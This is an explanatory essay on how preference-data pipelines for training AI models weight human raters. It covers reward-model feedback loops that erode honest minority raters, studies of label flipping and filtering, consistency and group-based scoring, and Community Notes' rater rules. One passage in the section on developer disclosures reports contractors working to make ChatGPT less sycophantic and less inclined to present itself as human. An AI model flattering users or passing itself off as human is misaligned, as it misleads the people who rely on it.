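In the example with majority verdicts, raters who agree with the reward model hold 60% of the weight at the start, 81% after 10 rounds and 92.5% after 20. A company tracking this figure would see steady improvement, even though no rater had changed an answer.

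As the weights change, the labels move from 0.6 in favor of A to 0.925. If A is the better response, each label's squared loss falls from 0.16 to 0.006. If B is better, it rises from 0.36 to 0.86. The company's records of votes, verdicts and weights are identical in both cases, so the company cannot tell from them which has happened. Hao and Duan's regret bound still holds, but it now limits how far the labels stray from the reward model's verdicts rather than from the truth.

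Testing the finished model with the same raters doesn't solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A good result shows that the model fits those raters' judgments, but those judgments may not capture what the designers care about.

### What a reward model adds to counting votes

A real reward model predicts preferences from the text of the responses, whereas the one in the example only counts votes. A real model's prediction can therefore be more accurate than the votes on a single pair. If Paul alone judges a pair and clicks the wrong button, a reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs would probably score the other response higher, and the system could detect his mistake.

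Generalizing also spreads biases. If most raters prefer long answers to requests for advice, a reward model may learn to favor length everywhere, including on factual questions where raters had no such preference. Raters who correctly choose a short factual answer then receive less weight. In preliminary experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to learn superficial patterns such as text formatting.

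Reward models may also exaggerate the majority's view. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favored one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label. A real reward model's verdicts may therefore be closer to the majority verdicts in the example than to the average ones, and raters in the minority would then lose weight faster.

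Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe another way the loop can strengthen itself. Their method, RW-DPO, gives less weight to individual labels that contradict the model being trained, and reverses a label if the contradiction is strong enough. As it does this, the model's preferences become stronger, so a fixed cutoff for what counts as a contradiction would flag more and more labels. RW-DPO prevents this by dividing each preference by the typical spread of preferences across the dataset before applying the cutoff.

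Luo and colleagues also simulated preferences with known right answers and flipped some of the labels. The table gives the error in the direction of the estimated preferences, meaning the relative weights the model gives to different features.

| Which labels were flipped | Uncorrected training | RW-DPO | Training on the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labels on obvious pairs | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |
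| A random selection | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| A selection tied to an irrelevant feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |

RW-DPO removed most of the avoidable error when raters made mistakes on obvious pairs, but almost none when the mistakes followed an irrelevant feature, as they would if raters favored length for its own sake. Random flips make preferences look weaker than they are, and RW-DPO was better at estimating the strength of preferences than at correcting their direction. A system that cannot correct the direction will keep penalizing the wrong raters.

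### Filtering and flipping labels

Most published systems use reward models to score individual labels rather than raters. This is circular in the same way if the reward model was trained on the labels it scores.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human preference data, changing only the order in which the models saw it. On about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one, despite having trained on those labels. Flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest scores improved the reward models.

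The researchers used GPT-4 as an outside check. On a separate validation set, it agreed with 96% of the human labels that the reward models supported most strongly, but only 16% of those they contradicted most strongly. The researchers also trained reward models on only the lowest-scoring pairs. These models did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping their training labels improved them. But minority tastes would produce the same pattern as mistakes. In the two-group example, a model trained only on the minority's votes would match 40% of all votes, and flipping its training labels would raise this to 60%.

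Reward models trained without flipping did better on the original human validation labels, while those trained with it were more stable on GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained without flipping had overfitted to noise in the human labels. Flipping may instead have moved the reward models away from the raters' preferences and toward GPT-4's. The study's final evaluation does not show which explanation is right, because the judge was another version of GPT-4.

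Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared reward models trained on the data they judged with six public reward models trained elsewhere. They removed or flipped the labels that each set of models rejected, trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting data, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Removal, own models | Flipping, own models | Removal, outside models | Flipping, outside models |
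|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs that outside models rejected gave the best score on all four datasets. Flipping labels was usually worse than leaving the data alone, whichever models chose which labels to flip. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the outside models rejected, they found many vague prompts that no label could fix and some labels that were correct. They point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so they could not calculate how often a method rejects a good one.

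The outside models may be less independent than they seem. Yeh and Li chose them from the top of a public leaderboard, and Liu and colleagues report that 16 of that leaderboard's top 20 models had the same base model or very similar training data. If the scoring model also had that base model or similar training data, it would favor data cleaned by similar models. As a partial check, Yeh and Li used GPT-4o as a judge, and it favored removal by outside models over removal by the data's own models on three of the four datasets.

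Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models from Skywork AI, had the most direct human check. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and used two reward models to decide which to keep. They trained one only on labels that people had verified and the other on labels from AI judges that had seen verified examples. They then had people judge samples of the pairs that the system had kept or flipped.

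| Reward models making the decision | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models combined | 71% | 60% |
| The two new models combined | 86% | 92% |

When the older models flipped a label, people preferred the original about 40% of the time. Human verification made a large difference here and also improved the reward models trained on the data. After eight rounds of filtering with human guidance, the average benchmark score was 79, or 83 with flipped pairs added. With only AI judges and a reward model, the score stalled at about 74, and adding flipped pairs made almost no difference.

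These checks provide little evidence about contested preferences. The project had fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide.

A better finished model doesn't prove that a method found the bad labels, either. In a test on a small language model, Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels. The model trained with RW-DPO beat one trained on the original labels in about 54% of comparisons, but at most half of the labels RW-DPO flagged were ones the researchers had flipped. A rival method, PLC-DPO, had the same average win rate, although the labels it corrected were no more likely to be flipped ones than labels picked at random. Both methods also improved the model when the researchers hadn't flipped any labels. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model judged the comparisons.

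The evidence of harm is therefore mostly about labels. Flipping labels to match a reward model's predictions often made the trained model worse, and filtering without human guidance stopped helping early. None of these studies tested whether honest dissenters lose weight from one reward model to the next, which remains an inference from the algebra. Cao and colleagues came closest when they compared their estimates of rater reliability with known values. The estimates were accurate, but GPT-4o's labels served as the truth, and the simulated raters differed only in how much random noise the researchers had added to their labels, so no group of raters shared a different taste.

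### Scoring each rater without their own data

One remedy is to score each rater with a reward model trained on the other raters' answers. With 100 raters this would take 100 reward models, but the company could divide the raters into ten groups and train ten models, each on all but one group's answers.

Scoring each rater with a reward model trained without their answers prevents raters from earning credit for agreeing with themselves. If Ines had judged nearly all the legal questions, a model trained on everyone's answers would have learned its legal preferences mostly from her, and would score her highly whether or not she was right. But a model trained without her answers would have little data on legal questions, and might give her a low score because she has expertise the other raters lack.

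The remedy does not protect a minority. Suppose six raters prefer A, four prefer B, and all have equal weights. Whichever rater the company leaves out, the rest still favor A, so majority verdicts are the same as before. With average verdicts, the minority does worse:

| Reward model trained on | Loss for a rater who prefers A | Loss for a rater who prefers B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten raters | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
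| The other nine raters | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Each rater's own vote had been pulling the average toward their view, and this helped the minority more.

### Anchoring the scores outside the loop

A fixed set of outside answers, such as experts' judgments, can reverse the drift when the majority is wrong, but only if it covers enough of the disputed pairs. Suppose B is the better response, and the company scores raters against outside answers on a fraction h of the disputed pairs and against the reward model on the rest. With majority verdicts, the majority's average loss is h and the minority's is 1 − h, so the minority gains weight only if outside answers cover more than half of the disputed pairs. With average verdicts and a 60–40 split, the threshold falls to a sixth. The company can avoid this threshold by calculating weights from the outside answers alone.

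The reward model can still help choose which pairs people should check. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with labels from an AI model, train a reward model on them, and send people the pairs where the two disagree. In the most extreme disagreements, the method flips the labels automatically. On two datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work. The method is weakest where the labels and the reward model strongly agree. People check a sample of these pairs that amounts to less than 0.1% of the data, so an error that both share could easily go unnoticed.

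Outside answers also reflect the tastes of whoever chose them. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each training label raises or lowers a reward model's error on a small trusted set. To detect a bias toward long responses, they built a trusted set in which the preferred responses were helpful and short. Such a set would favor Ruth, who likes short answers, while one with long preferred responses would count against her. When people reviewed 100 real labels that the method had flagged, they judged 47 to be wrong, so automatically penalizing every flagged label would have hurt many raters who had made no clear mistake.

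A fixed set of trusted pairs also becomes outdated because the model in training changes its style from round to round. After several months, the trusted pairs may look little like the ones raters are judging, so the company has to add new pairs regularly.

Checking raters' consistency requires neither outside answers nor a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions, rewording them, and changing the order of the responses. The company can average the resulting scores or use only the lowest. Both groups in the example are perfectly consistent, so they would keep their 60% and 40% shares.

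### Weight floors and resets

A floor limits how much influence any rater can lose. If no rater can fall below half of an equal share, a minority of four raters out of ten always keeps at least 20% of the weight. The weights still drift in the same direction, and with majority verdicts A still wins every round, but the minority recovers faster if better information arrives. For example, if the company switches after 20 rounds to outside answers, which favor B, the minority needs 14 rounds to regain half of the weight with the floor and 24 without it. The drawback is that four raters who click at random would also keep 20% of the weight.

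Periodically resetting the weights has a similar drawback, because it restores the influence of careless raters along with that of honest dissenters. With majority verdicts and a reset every ten rounds, the minority's share would cycle between 40% and about 20%, averaging 30%, and the original 60–40 majority would still decide every verdict. Resetting the weights also leaves the reward model unchanged. If the company keeps training the same model, that model starts each cycle with preferences it learned from the earlier, more lopsided labels. To remove the effect of those labels, the company would have to retrain the reward model from the original votes with equal weights.

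## Telling honest minority raters from inaccurate ones

Floors and resets do not distinguish careless raters from honest dissenters. Scoring raters against real users' choices does not separate them either. Hao and Duan's update rewards raters for predicting what users will prefer, so a rater who honestly reports an unusual taste loses weight just as an inaccurate rater does.

### Scoring a preference as a forecast

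Suppose 70% of users prefer response A to response B, while Ruth's own preference for A is 0.1. The reference answer is one user's choice, so it favors A with probability 0.7. If Ruth reports r, her expected squared loss is

(r − 0.7)² + 0.21

The table shows her penalty for each of three possible reports over 50 rounds, with the same split and a step size of 0.1. The last column compares her expected raw weight with that of a rater who always reports 0.7.

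| Ruth's report | Expected loss per round | Relative weight after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, her forecast of users' choices | 0.21 | 100% |
| 0.4, a compromise | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.1, her own preference | 0.57 | 15% |

If Ruth knows what users like, she gains by reporting the majority's taste instead of her own. The proof of truthfulness still holds for forecasts, since 0.7 is what she expects of users. It extends to preferences only because Hao and Duan assume that a rater's preference is also their forecast. That assumption fits poorly with the paper's premise that raters have diverse preferences. If one rater puts the chance that users prefer A at 90% and another puts it at 10%, at least one of them is badly wrong about users, even if both report their own preferences accurately.

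The update can make a correct label less accurate. Suppose ten raters mirror the users exactly, so seven always vote for A and three for B. Their plain average is 0.70, the best possible forecast. After 50 rounds of the update, the three B voters' combined share has fallen from 30% to 5% and the label has risen to 0.95. A reward model that fitted this label would score A almost 3 points above B, instead of 0.8. The label's expected loss rises from 0.21 to 0.27, although every rater voted honestly. The regret guarantee still holds because it compares the label with the best single rater, an A voter, whose expected loss is 0.30.

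One fix is to ask raters which response they prefer and what share of users would prefer it. The company scores only the second answer, so Ruth can answer 0.1 to the first question and 0.7 to the second without her ratings losing weight. This takes more of the raters' time, and the company doesn't reward them for answering the first question carefully unless it adds a surprise-based score such as the Bayesian truth serum.

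### Whether dissent should cost a rater weight

Down-weighting raters can be justified when questions have right answers. Coyne accepts removing raters who diverge too far when their job is to apply the designers' standards, and treats agreement as useful evidence when raters report facts. A more general argument comes from cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. As *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) explains, a group's typical answer is often accurate, so people who come close to it on many questions probably know more.

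Careless raters also disagree with the majority. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) warn in *NUTMEG* that training on every raw label gives too much influence to mistakes and sabotage. Some answers are useless even as a record of the rater's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They recommend excluding or down-weighting answers like these.

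By contrast, *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that companies can reach high agreement scores by removing divergent raters, then mistake that agreement for quality. This is a particular concern for judgments of toxicity and safety, where the paper argues there is no universal truth. Coyne adds that dissenters may be more accurate even on factual questions, since people in a particular social position can sometimes foresee harms that outsiders miss.

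Treating one response as the right answer can also overlook other good ones. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three participants judged which responses to each of 107 prompts were acceptable. For 85 prompts, at least two participants accepted two or more responses. Two out of three is a low threshold, since a response that half the population accepts would meet it half the time. Still, a rater who chooses the less popular of two acceptable responses has not made an error.

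These positions conflict less than they appear to. Down-weighting a dissenting rater is defensible when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on who is judging and the rater got it wrong, but an agreement rate doesn't establish either condition.

### Who loses influence under agreement-based filters

Raters' disagreements are partly related to their backgrounds. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people recruited through Prolific rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with an emphasis on borderline cases. Frequent social media users and people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. If a company hired few people from one of these groups, scoring by agreement would tend to reduce that group's influence.

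The differences were small, however. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits, while the prompts' content explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts. But the figures also mean that someone's background is of little use in predicting how they will rate a particular prompt.

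The most direct evidence on removal comes from *Balancing Quality and Variation* by Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), who considered 22 datasets and found only two still available with the spammers' answers included. In the first, 123 people judged the safety of 350 items on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of these raters as spammers. In the second, 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their working lives on a seven-point scale.

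The researchers ranked the raters by three methods and removed the lowest-ranked. The first method was average pairwise agreement, corrected for chance. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to Dawid–Skene and estimates how often each rater is spamming.

On the Mechanical Turk data, no method at any cutoff classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. Removing raters improves this accuracy only if more than half of those removed are spammers, so at every cutoff at least half of the raters removed were genuine. On the safety data, MACE and pairwise agreement beat keeping everyone only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2–4%. Heavier filtering generally narrowed the range of opinions and eventually moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters.

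The methods failed partly because they rely on spammers answering at random. Most real spammers answered in much the same patterns as everyone else, and the recognizable ones gave unusually fixed answers. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with other raters more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. When the researchers added simulated spammers who answered randomly, all three methods worked well.

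The spammer labels came from attention checks and other fallible evidence, and neither dataset contains preference pairs. The study also tested removing raters rather than gradually changing their weights. Dynamic weighting lowers the influence of every rater who does worse than the best one, so it affects far more than the bottom 2–4% of raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues filtered the PluriHarms raters by the consistency of each rater's own scores, not by agreement between raters, and 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, they compared the variance of the rater's scores within the theme with the variance in random sets of that rater's scores, and called the rater inconsistent if the two were similar. They then split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50.

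Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts relative to drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure is probably the sum, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flipped about 11% of verdicts. Some of these flips could be due to chance, because each vote had only five raters and the researchers did not test a random half for comparison.

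Filtering out the less consistent half of raters makes a model's standard of harm stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Background traits did not predict inconsistency, which suggests that the filter removes lenient raters rather than a demographic group. The filter may also penalize careful reading. PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on the same theme, and a rater who distinguishes between them will have more varied scores within that theme than one who reacts only to the topic.

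### What each check can separate

An example shows why agreement is a poor test and what might replace it. Suppose half of the pairs have a clearly better response, and it is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. On the other half, most people prefer the longer response and a minority prefers the shorter. Careful raters make no mistakes, and the system randomizes the order of the responses. The table gives the expected score of five raters under five checks.

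| Rater | Matches majority's view | Matches own earlier answer | Same, with the order swapped | Matches own group's view | Right on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority taste | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, minority taste | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
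| Always picks the longer | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% in the majority group, 25% in the minority | 50% |

Scoring raters by their agreement with the majority gives the careful minority rater the same score as a coin flipper, and a lower score than someone who picks the longer response without reading. Comparing raters with their own group gives the careful raters a perfect score and all three careless raters a lower one, and so does testing them on pairs where one response is clearly better. But the group check works only if the company knows which raters share a taste. Real raters are less clear-cut than these five, and each check has drawbacks.

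### Scoring raters on their own consistency

Repeating pairs protects honest minorities because other people's opinions don't enter the score. In the model that Liu and colleagues use for monitoring raters,

match rate = 1/2 + η(c − 1/2)

where η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully and c is how often a careful rater gives the same answer twice. The earlier example put c at 99%.

A small test with people gives a much lower figure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared personalized chatbot responses and judged some pairs again three days later. They favored the same response both times in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Carelessness may explain some of the changes, so careful raters could be more consistent.

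This difference greatly affects how many repeats the company needs. To tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful on 80% of pairs, with a 5% chance of error either way, it would need about 50 repeats if c is 0.99 and about 1,900 if c is 0.68. Repeating only the pairs on which raters had strong preferences would still take almost 1,000.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, a pass mark of 12 matches and c at 0.68, about a quarter of raters who answer by coin flip would pass and a sixth of careful raters would fail. A test this small can justify a closer look at a rater's work, but it is hardly enough to justify dismissing the rater.

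In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants judged which actions a robot should take in 1,800 everyday scenes, answered the same 20 scenes twice, and received a weight equal to their consistency. For two-way choices, this method would give careless raters too much weight. Someone flipping a coin would match their own earlier answers half the time and get a weight of 0.5, almost three quarters of a careful rater's 0.68. Solving the formula above for η gives a better weight, because it is zero for the coin flipper.

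Some spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' data could be identified because they always gave the same answer. Such raters would get perfect scores on repeated pairs unless the company swapped the order of the responses. Scoring raters on consistency also doesn't reward expertise, since a rater who misses the same bug in a piece of code both times is fully consistent.

### Scoring raters within groups

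A company can instead compare Ruth with others who share her outlook. In their model, NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues assume that each item has one true label per group. A rater gives their group's label with a probability that measures their competence, and otherwise spams, choosing labels by personal habit. The model estimates the labels and competences together, much as Dawid–Skene does, but disagreeing with another group doesn't lower a rater's estimated competence.

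In a simulation, 150 raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority, labeled 500 items, with five labels per item. NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE, Dawid–Skene and majority voting missed more of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy on the majority's labels.

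Recovering the view of a smaller minority takes many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item recovered its view 92% of the time. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item did not reach that rate. If the company assigns five raters to each item at random, about 59% of items will have no label from a 10% minority. Deliberately assigning minority raters to each item is cheaper than buying more labels from everyone.

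The simulation suited NUTMEG because everyone in a group shared one opinion. On real ratings, Ivey and colleagues grouped people by gender, age, race or education and trained models to predict each group's answers. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness better than those trained on labels from majority voting or MACE, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. The weak link between background and ratings in PluriHarms also suggests that demographic groups may be poor stand-ins for shared views. Collecting demographic data creates a privacy risk too.

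Group scoring gives raters new ways to gain influence. If the company reserves a fixed share of the weight for a small group, people may falsely claim to belong to it. A small group is also easier to take over. In a group of five, three colluding raters form a majority and make the other two look incompetent.

### Finding several consensus views in the answers

Other methods infer groups from the answers instead of asking about raters' backgrounds. The original version of cultural consensus theory assumes a single shared view. According to *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), it estimates each person's "competence" from the pattern of agreement between people, then weights their answers by competence to calculate the consensus.

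If six careful raters have the majority taste and four have the minority taste, then on the pairs in the table above, two raters with the same taste always agree and two with different tastes agree half the time. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one, to correct for chance, gives 1 within each group and 0 between them. The majority's view is the single view that best explains this pattern, so the six majority raters get a competence of 1 and the four minority raters get 0, as four coin flippers would. If the groups disagreed on only a quarter of pairs, the competences would be 0.94 and 0.77.

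Unlike coin flippers, the minority raters agree with each other. Researchers can look for this second pattern of agreement with models that allow more than one consensus. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* builds on one such model. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) also links each group's view to a neural network's numerical descriptions of the items, so that the model can predict what a group would think of an item nobody has rated. This would help with chatbot responses, most of which appear in only one comparison. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) similarly clusters raters by agreement and models each cluster's answers in subjective tasks, including tasks in languages with little training data.

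Preferences can also vary by degree instead of falling into separate camps. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called low-rank reward modeling, which learns a few shared scoring functions and describes each rater as a mixture of them:

rater's score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

Each v is a shared scoring function, and each w is how much the rater cares about it. Once the company has learned the functions, it needs only a few comparisons to fit a new rater. For example, one function might reward detail and another brevity. Ruth's answers would then change her mixture of the two without reducing her influence. But a taste that few raters share may not fit any mixture of the functions, and the model would then misrepresent it.

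All these methods detect who agrees with whom, which leaves them open to collusion. Raters who coordinate their answers look the same as a group with a distinctive culture, and so do raters who share a misconception. A small ring of colluders would lose weight under a single-consensus model, but might get a consensus of its own under a model with several views. The company would still need clear pairs to find out whether a group's members are reading the responses.

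### Limiting accuracy scores to questions of fact

The simplest protection is to leave matters of taste out of the accuracy score, since even a modest number of them can reduce an honest minority rater's weight. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in each batch are like the one that opened this section, and Ruth is as good as anyone on the rest, with a loss of 0.05. At a step size of 0.1, she would have only 70% of a forecaster's weight after 50 rounds if she reported her own taste. If the company scored only the other four fifths, she would lose no weight relative to the forecaster.

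Someone has to sort the questions, and many don't fit a single category. Coyne notes that helpfulness alone combines correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The winner of the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne would let a representative body decide whether a chatbot should answer or decline when asked about it. Separate training pipelines for different qualities also use more computing power, and the company must still decide how to weigh those qualities when they conflict.

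The weights are noisier when fewer pairs are scored. Raters may also recognize the factual questions and put effort only into those. It makes sense to use the weights only on factual labels and to count all attentive raters equally on questions of taste.

### Choosing the panel openly

A developer can also decide whose views should count before collecting any answers. Coyne's example is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. It models every rater in the dataset and lets the developer specify which people or groups should decide a question, and in what proportions. For toxic comments, a developer might give more seats to the people such comments usually target. A rater's influence then depends on an explicit choice about representation instead of their record of agreement.

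Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that giving proper weight to groups outside the majority lowered their classifier's measured performance, and argued that no classifier can satisfy everyone. *The Consensus Trap* would question that measurement, since accuracy against a single set of labels can hide poor performance for marginalized users. A company can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for each group.

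A minority can have seats on a panel without influencing its decisions. If seven members prefer A and three prefer B, a majority vote chooses A every time, as it would without the three. Coyne recommends keeping the proportion who prefer A, here 0.7, when the aim is to measure a community's standards. Majority rule is easier to justify when a panel makes binding decisions on many different issues, because people who lose one vote can win others, but a group that loses every time has a stronger complaint.

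Fixed seats also remove the reward for copying the majority, as long as the company judges members on how carefully they rate, not on which answers they prefer. The company could decide whether Ruth keeps her seat by testing her on pairs with a clear answer and on repeated pairs with the order swapped. If she fails, it could replace her with somebody of similar outlook. The remaining way to manipulate the panel is through selection, since applicants can misstate their views or background and the company can choose members who will give the answers it wants.

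## How operating systems score and weight raters

OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they choose and dismiss raters. The companies' 2022 papers and 2026 reporting on OpenAI's contractors don't mention giving each rater a weight that changes with their record, though a company could do this without disclosing it. The closest public example is Community Notes, a program on the social network X in which volunteers write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. X publishes the program's code and data, including the rule for deciding whose ratings count, and now trains AI models on the results.

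### What AI developers disclose

OpenAI tested applicants before hiring them as raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following models. According to Coyne, the company compared applicants' judgments with its researchers' and set a flexible cutoff at 75% agreement. It also graded responses that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. The researchers said they were aligning the models "to our preferences", so testing for agreement suited their aim. But it also made people who disagreed with the researchers less likely to become raters, and later weighting could not recover the views of those who weren't hired.

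Anthropic did nearly the opposite that year, choosing raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose data was very poor. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Coyne notes that Anthropic also discussed hard cases with raters in a shared chat channel, which made their judgments less independent.

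*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) describes a more recent project in which researchers trained raters and then weighted them equally. Fourteen raters, ten from outside and four in-house experts, scored the neutrality of answers from 0 to 5. The outside raters read Wikipedia's definition of neutrality and practiced on half of the data before scoring the other half. Three to five people scored each answer, and the final score was the unweighted average. About 75% of scores were within 0.5 of that average, which leaves little for weighting to change. This slightly overstates the raters' agreement, because each rater's own score is part of the average. With three raters, someone who differs from the other two by 0.75 is only 0.5 from the average.

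The most detailed recent account of OpenAI's practice comes from journalism. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described internal documents that have some contractors review others' work. Reviewers look for signs that a rater has used AI, such as repetitive wording or very fast work. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

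Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Dismissal cuts a rater's influence to zero, but these accounts do not describe how OpenAI combines the remaining raters' ratings.

### How Community Notes scores a rater

Volunteers mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then gives the note a status of Helpful, Not Helpful or, if raters reach no consensus, Needs More Ratings. X shows only Helpful notes to the general public.

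The algorithm scores the notes, uses the results to score the raters, and then scores the notes again using only ratings from people with good enough records. X sets out the rule in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*:

rater score = (matches − 10 × abuse errors) / valid ratings

A match is a valid rating that agrees with the note's final status. An abuse error is a helpful rating on a note that other raters overwhelmingly tagged as harassment or abuse. To be valid, a rating must come within 48 hours of the note's creation, after which X publishes the ratings. It must also come before the note first becomes Helpful or Not Helpful, so that raters can't improve their scores by copying a known result. If the note later switches between these statuses, ratings made before the latest switch are valid.

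A rater needs at least ten ratings in total, one valid rating and a score of 0.66. People who also write notes must meet further conditions. For example, the share of their notes that became Helpful must be at least five times the share that became Not Helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm using code from June 2025 and describe a similar two-thirds cutoff for raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

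Suppose Ines and Ruth have each made 30 valid ratings. Ines matched the final status on 24 of them, so her score is 0.80 and her ratings count in full. Ruth matched on 18, so her score is 0.60 and the final scoring excludes her ratings. They would count again if she matched on her next six. A single abuse error would cut Ines's score to 0.47. Even a rater with a perfect record needs at least 30 valid ratings for their ratings to still count after one abuse error.

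Unlike Hao and Duan's gradual update, this cutoff never gives anyone more influence than an ordinary rater, so a slightly better record never leads to dominance. But a rater who would otherwise match every time could deliberately misrate a third of notes and keep full influence.

The cutoff is also unreliable for raters with short records. The table gives the chance of passing it for a rater whose ratings match the final status 75% of the time and for one who flips a coin to choose between helpful and not helpful, assuming neither makes an abuse error.

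| Valid ratings so far | Matches 75% of the time | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 78% | 17% |
| 50 | 94% | 2% |

Under this score, a rating is correct if it agrees with a status that the raters themselves produced. X does not check ratings against professional fact-checks or any other outside answer, so a rater who correctly spots an error that everyone else missed loses score.

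Contributors also see a number called Rating Impact. According to X, as quoted by Social Media Today, it rises when a contributor's early rating of a note matches the note's later status, and falls when the rating is the opposite. New contributors need a Rating Impact of 5 before they can write notes, which gives them a reason to predict a note's eventual status instead of giving their own opinion. They can also skip notes that look contested, because they choose which notes to rate.

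### Agreement across viewpoints

A simple majority can't make a note Helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that the algorithm fits to the ratings, which it codes as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful:

rating = overall average tendency + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

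The algorithm infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without asking raters about their politics. A note's helpfulness score counts only the approval that viewpoints and leniency do not explain. Fitting the formula penalizes large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, which favors explaining a rating by viewpoint where possible. Truong and colleagues give the basic test for publication as a helpfulness above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

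Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and the overall tendency and leniency add up to 0.2 for everyone. The table shows two notes, with values that fit the formula exactly when we ignore the penalties.

| Note | Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Plain average | Helpfulness | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
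| B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

A plain average ranks A higher, but only B passes the test. The size of each side doesn't affect helpfulness here, because the formula in effect takes the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates.

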